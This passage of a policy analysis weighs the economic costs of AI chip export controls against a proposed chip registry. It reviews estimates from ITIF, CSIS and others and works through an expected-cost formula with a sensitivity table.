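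The newest modelled estimate is a year older and covers every kind of semiconductor. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimated that American companies would lose about $8 billion in revenue in the first year if their chip sales to China fell by a tenth, $19 billion if they fell by a quarter, and $77 billion if they stopped entirely. ITIF assumed that companies spend a fixed 17.7 percent of revenue on research and development, so the $77 billion loss would cut that spending by about $14 billion.

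ITIF's totals are too high for a rule that covers only AI chips, because they include memory, sensors and many other products. They also don't account for American companies selling the same chips to other buyers.

### Do controls harm or protect American competitiveness?

Critics of export controls argue that losing sales eventually leads chip companies to do less research. These companies have very high fixed costs, and American ones spent nearly $50 billion on capital in 2022, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. A company that sells more chips can spread these costs over more units, charge less and invest more in the next product. Brookings adds that a right of first refusal would lower the price of American chips, since foreign buyers would know they could lose any deal at the last minute.

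American Action Forum warns that foreign competitors would take over the lost sales and cites an estimate that South Korean companies could gain $21 billion. That figure matches the one in ITIF's scenario for a complete end to American chip sales to China, which is far more drastic than the GAIN AI Act. About $16 billion of the gain is in memory chips, so the estimate is little help in judging competition in AI processors.

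The link between sales and research spending has also been weak so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after the controls of October 2022. Research spending rose by 68 percent at companies affected by the controls and by 27 percent at the others. CSIS does not conclude that the controls helped. The affected companies were selling into the AI boom and might have grown faster without the controls. The boom outweighed any harm from the controls, but in a slump that harm might not be offset.

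The CSIS and New York Fed studies conflict less than they seem to, because a company can lose sales and cut jobs while protecting its long-term investment. Crosignani and colleagues found this pattern in capital spending.

Supporters of the controls are more concerned with AI developers than with chip vendors. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) argues that computing power is the only part of AI in which the United States clearly leads China. The best American chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans implied a seventeenfold gap by late 2027. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The policy BIS adopted in January 2026 has a ceiling of about 900,000 chips.

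On this view, a restriction can reduce Nvidia's sales and still help American AI companies. McGuire points out that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, which could not get enough chips.

ITIF replies that the controls push China to replace American chips sooner. In 2025 it cited analysts who expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. But McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as the H100. The New York Fed study partly supports ITIF, since Chinese companies on the export-control lists did find new Chinese suppliers. However, ordinary components are much easier to replace than leading AI chips, which Chinese factories struggle to make without foreign equipment.

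ITIF supports limits on the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which McGuire considers the main reason Huawei's progress has stalled. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about finished chips, which a registry would track. For now the evidence favours McGuire, because Nvidia has doubled its revenue while expecting almost no revenue from Chinese data centres. That could change if demand elsewhere weakens or Chinese factories overcome their equipment problem.

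None of this evidence applies directly to a compute cap, because a vendor facing an export limit can sell its chips to American customers instead, while a cap would restrict those customers too. The largest cloud companies provided $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter, according to secwatch.observer. A strict cap could therefore affect far more of Nvidia's business than the loss of the H20 did.

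### The expected cost of a registry

A registry's economic cost includes its direct cost and any change it makes to the likelihood and cost of a later restriction. For one possible restriction:

change in expected economic cost = C + p1·L1 − p0·L0

- C is the direct cost of the registry.
- p1 is the probability of the restriction with a registry, and p0 is the probability without one.
- L1 is the restriction's net economic loss with a registry, and L0 is the loss without one.

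"Net" means that a sale moved from a Chinese customer to an American one doesn't count as a loss, except for any difference in price.

Suppose the registry costs $0.1 billion and raises the chance of a restriction from 10 to 15 percent, perhaps because officials could now enforce it. If the restriction would cost $20 billion with or without the registry, the expected loss from it rises from $2 billion to $3 billion. The registry's total expected cost is that $1 billion increase plus its own $0.1 billion, or $1.1 billion.

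Now suppose that better records allow a narrower rule, such as a ban on sales to 20 suspect companies instead of a whole country, and that it costs only $10 billion. The expected loss with a registry is then 15 percent of $10 billion, or $1.5 billion. That is $0.4 billion less than without the registry, even though the registry makes a restriction more likely.

Rearranging the formula separates these two effects:

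change in expected economic cost = C + (p1 − p0)·L0 + p1·(L1 − L0)

In the second example, the higher probability adds $1 billion in costs and the narrower rule saves $1.5 billion. After the $0.1 billion in direct costs, the net saving is $0.4 billion.

All these inputs are illustrative. A $20 billion loss is close to ITIF's estimate for losing a quarter of American chip sales to China, but no comparable figure exists for a compute cap.

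### Which input matters most?

The table starts from the first example, in which the registry adds $1.1 billion, and changes one row at a time. A minus sign means the registry saves money.

| Input | Starting value | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $0.1 billion | $1.05 billion | $1.2 billion |
| p0 | 10% | $2.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| L0 | $20 billion | $2.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |
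| p1 | 15% | −$0.4 billion | $4.1 billion |
| L1 | $20 billion | −$0.4 billion | $4.1 billion |
| L0 and L1 together | $20 billion each | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion |

The result depends most on p1 and L1, the probability and the loss with a registry. L1 is probably more important in practice, because it is harder to estimate and lawmakers can influence it by how they write the rule. Its effect depends on how it compares with L0. If both losses double, the result rises by only $1 billion, but if L1 alone doubles, the result rises by $3 billion. To break even in this example, the registry would have to make the restriction about 37 percent cheaper.

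The break-even point differs greatly between restrictions. A registry may hardly change the chance of another export ban. If that chance stays at 10 percent, the registry breaks even if it cuts the cost of a $20 billion ban by 5 percent. If a registry raised the chance of a compute cap from 2 to 6 percent, it would have to cut the cost of the cap by 75 percent to break even. A full estimate would add up the results for all likely restrictions and count the registry's own cost, C, only once.

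The direct cost, C, matters least in the table, but it can still change the result in a close case. C has to cover the whole period in which the restriction might be imposed. If the registry cost $0.1 billion every year for ten years, C would be $1 billion, ignoring interest. The narrower rule would then save less than the registry cost, turning the $0.4 billion saving into a $0.5 billion cost.

### What the formula leaves out

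The formula omits the security and safety benefits for which governments restrict chips. Suppose the $20 billion restriction would also prevent $30 billion of harm, with or without a registry. By making the restriction 5 percentage points more likely, the registry would bring an expected benefit of $1.5 billion, turning the $1.1 billion cost in the first example into a gain of $0.4 billion. Supporters of an international halt think it could prevent a catastrophe, in which case the benefit would be far larger than $30 billion. Someone who thinks the danger is small would put the benefit near zero. The formula also omits the benefit of catching more smugglers under existing rules.

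The size of L depends on which countries' losses it includes. In ITIF's model, foreign companies gain all the sales that American companies lose, so a $77 billion loss for the United States does not reduce worldwide sales. Crosignani and colleagues also found that non-American suppliers to the listed Chinese companies earned more after the controls. Chinese buyers still lose if the replacements are worse or more expensive. Negotiators working on an international halt would have to count those buyers' losses, though an American official might not.

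The formula also gives only a total and doesn't show how the loss is distributed. Nvidia still made a profit of $18.8 billion in the quarter when it took its $4.5 billion charge. The same loss divided among 450 start-ups would be $10 million each, which could put many of them out of business. Besides the job cuts, Crosignani and colleagues found that banks charged affected suppliers higher interest and lent to them for shorter periods. Some of the loss also reaches ordinary savers, as Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds holding the suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns.
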